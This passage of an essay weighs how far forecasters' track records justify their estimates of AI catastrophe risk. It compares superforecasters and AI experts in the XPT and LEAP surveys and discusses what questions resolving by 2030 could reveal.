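| 5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 9.3% |

If she thinks catastrophes happen mostly when AI advances too fast for anyone to control it, she belongs in one of the last two rows and should be considerably more worried than before. If she thinks early progress gives society a useful warning, she may belong in the first row, and the gold medal should reassure her. She can't use her mistake about the Olympiad to determine which row is right.

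Most forecasters seem to accept that faster progress means more danger. LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when they assumed rapid progress, and the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Correcting a mistake about timing could therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate a good deal, though not to the AI experts' 3%.

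Superforecasters expect more of AI than they used to, but they haven't become much more worried about it. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was only slightly higher in LEAP's 2026 survey than in the XPT four years earlier. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that their lower estimates no longer depend mainly on expecting AI to be weak.

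In biology, too, expected harm did not rise with AI capability. AI matched top virologists on a test years earlier than most forecasters had expected, but a later survey found no higher estimate of the outbreak risk.

Forecasters can also be right about capability and wrong about its effects. In an AI Digest survey, people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior people who expected advanced AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe. As a group they were about right on benchmarks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Their success with benchmarks is a reason to listen to them about next year's benchmarks, but using it to support their estimates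 of catastrophe requires the same third premise.

### From a good record to a low estimate

Sceptics can make the opposite argument:

1. Superforecasters predict events more accurately than most people.
2. People who predict ordinary events more accurately also judge the risk of an AI catastrophe more accurately.
3. Superforecasters give low estimates of that risk.
4. The risk is therefore probably low.

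The first premise has good support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, credits a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015 with showing that careful scoring can identify unusually good forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That advantage is impressive, but the XPT asked about 2100, more than 90 times as far ahead as 300 days.

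The XPT's own data count against the second premise. If skill at ordinary questions led people to low estimates of existential risk, the more accurate participants should have given lower estimates than the less accurate ones, and they didn't. But nearly everyone in the tournament was a much better forecaster than the public, so the data can't show whether skill matters across a wider range of ability.

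Superforecasters also did worse than AI experts on the questions closest to catastrophic AI risk. They have a better record on politics than on AI benchmarks, which is relevant because a catastrophe depends on how governments, companies and armies behave. But nobody has tested them on how institutions respond to machines more capable than people.

Short-run questions also tend to favour people who expect little to happen. Individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. The same algorithm would put the chance of human extinction at zero every year. Its good score on short-run questions doesn't show that the chance is zero, so a good score on similar questions isn't enough to support a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% either.

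AI forecasting systems are a recent example of skill that did not carry over to a new kind of question. They now equal or beat the best humans at traditional forecasting, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how one event would affect the chance of another, they did significantly worse. Human forecasters may adapt better, but they need the same kind of test before anyone relies on their estimates about extinction.

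Superforecasters may still be right. Most predictions of the end of the world have failed, so people who check how often such claims come true have good reason to start with a low probability. A reader can find this argument persuasive whatever the forecaster's record.

### What the 2030 results could add

The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, but if no catastrophe has happened by then, that will provide almost no evidence about which group was right. The AI experts' median forecast implied a 99.65% chance of avoiding one, and the superforecasters' implied 99.99%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99.99 / 99.65, or about 1.003. If there is still no catastrophe by 2050, the factor will be only about 1.04, based on the two groups' forecasts for that date.

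The groups differ more on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts' view of the speed of AI progress by nine to one, but it won't settle whether the systems are dangerous.

In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues had sceptical and concerned participants search together for more useful questions, ones that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the risk the most. This tests the connection between capability and harm more directly, because participants must say in advance how a result would affect their estimates.

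*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments about AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the organisers also kept separate records for biologists, physicists and economists, they could find out how well scientists outside machine learning predict AI progress.
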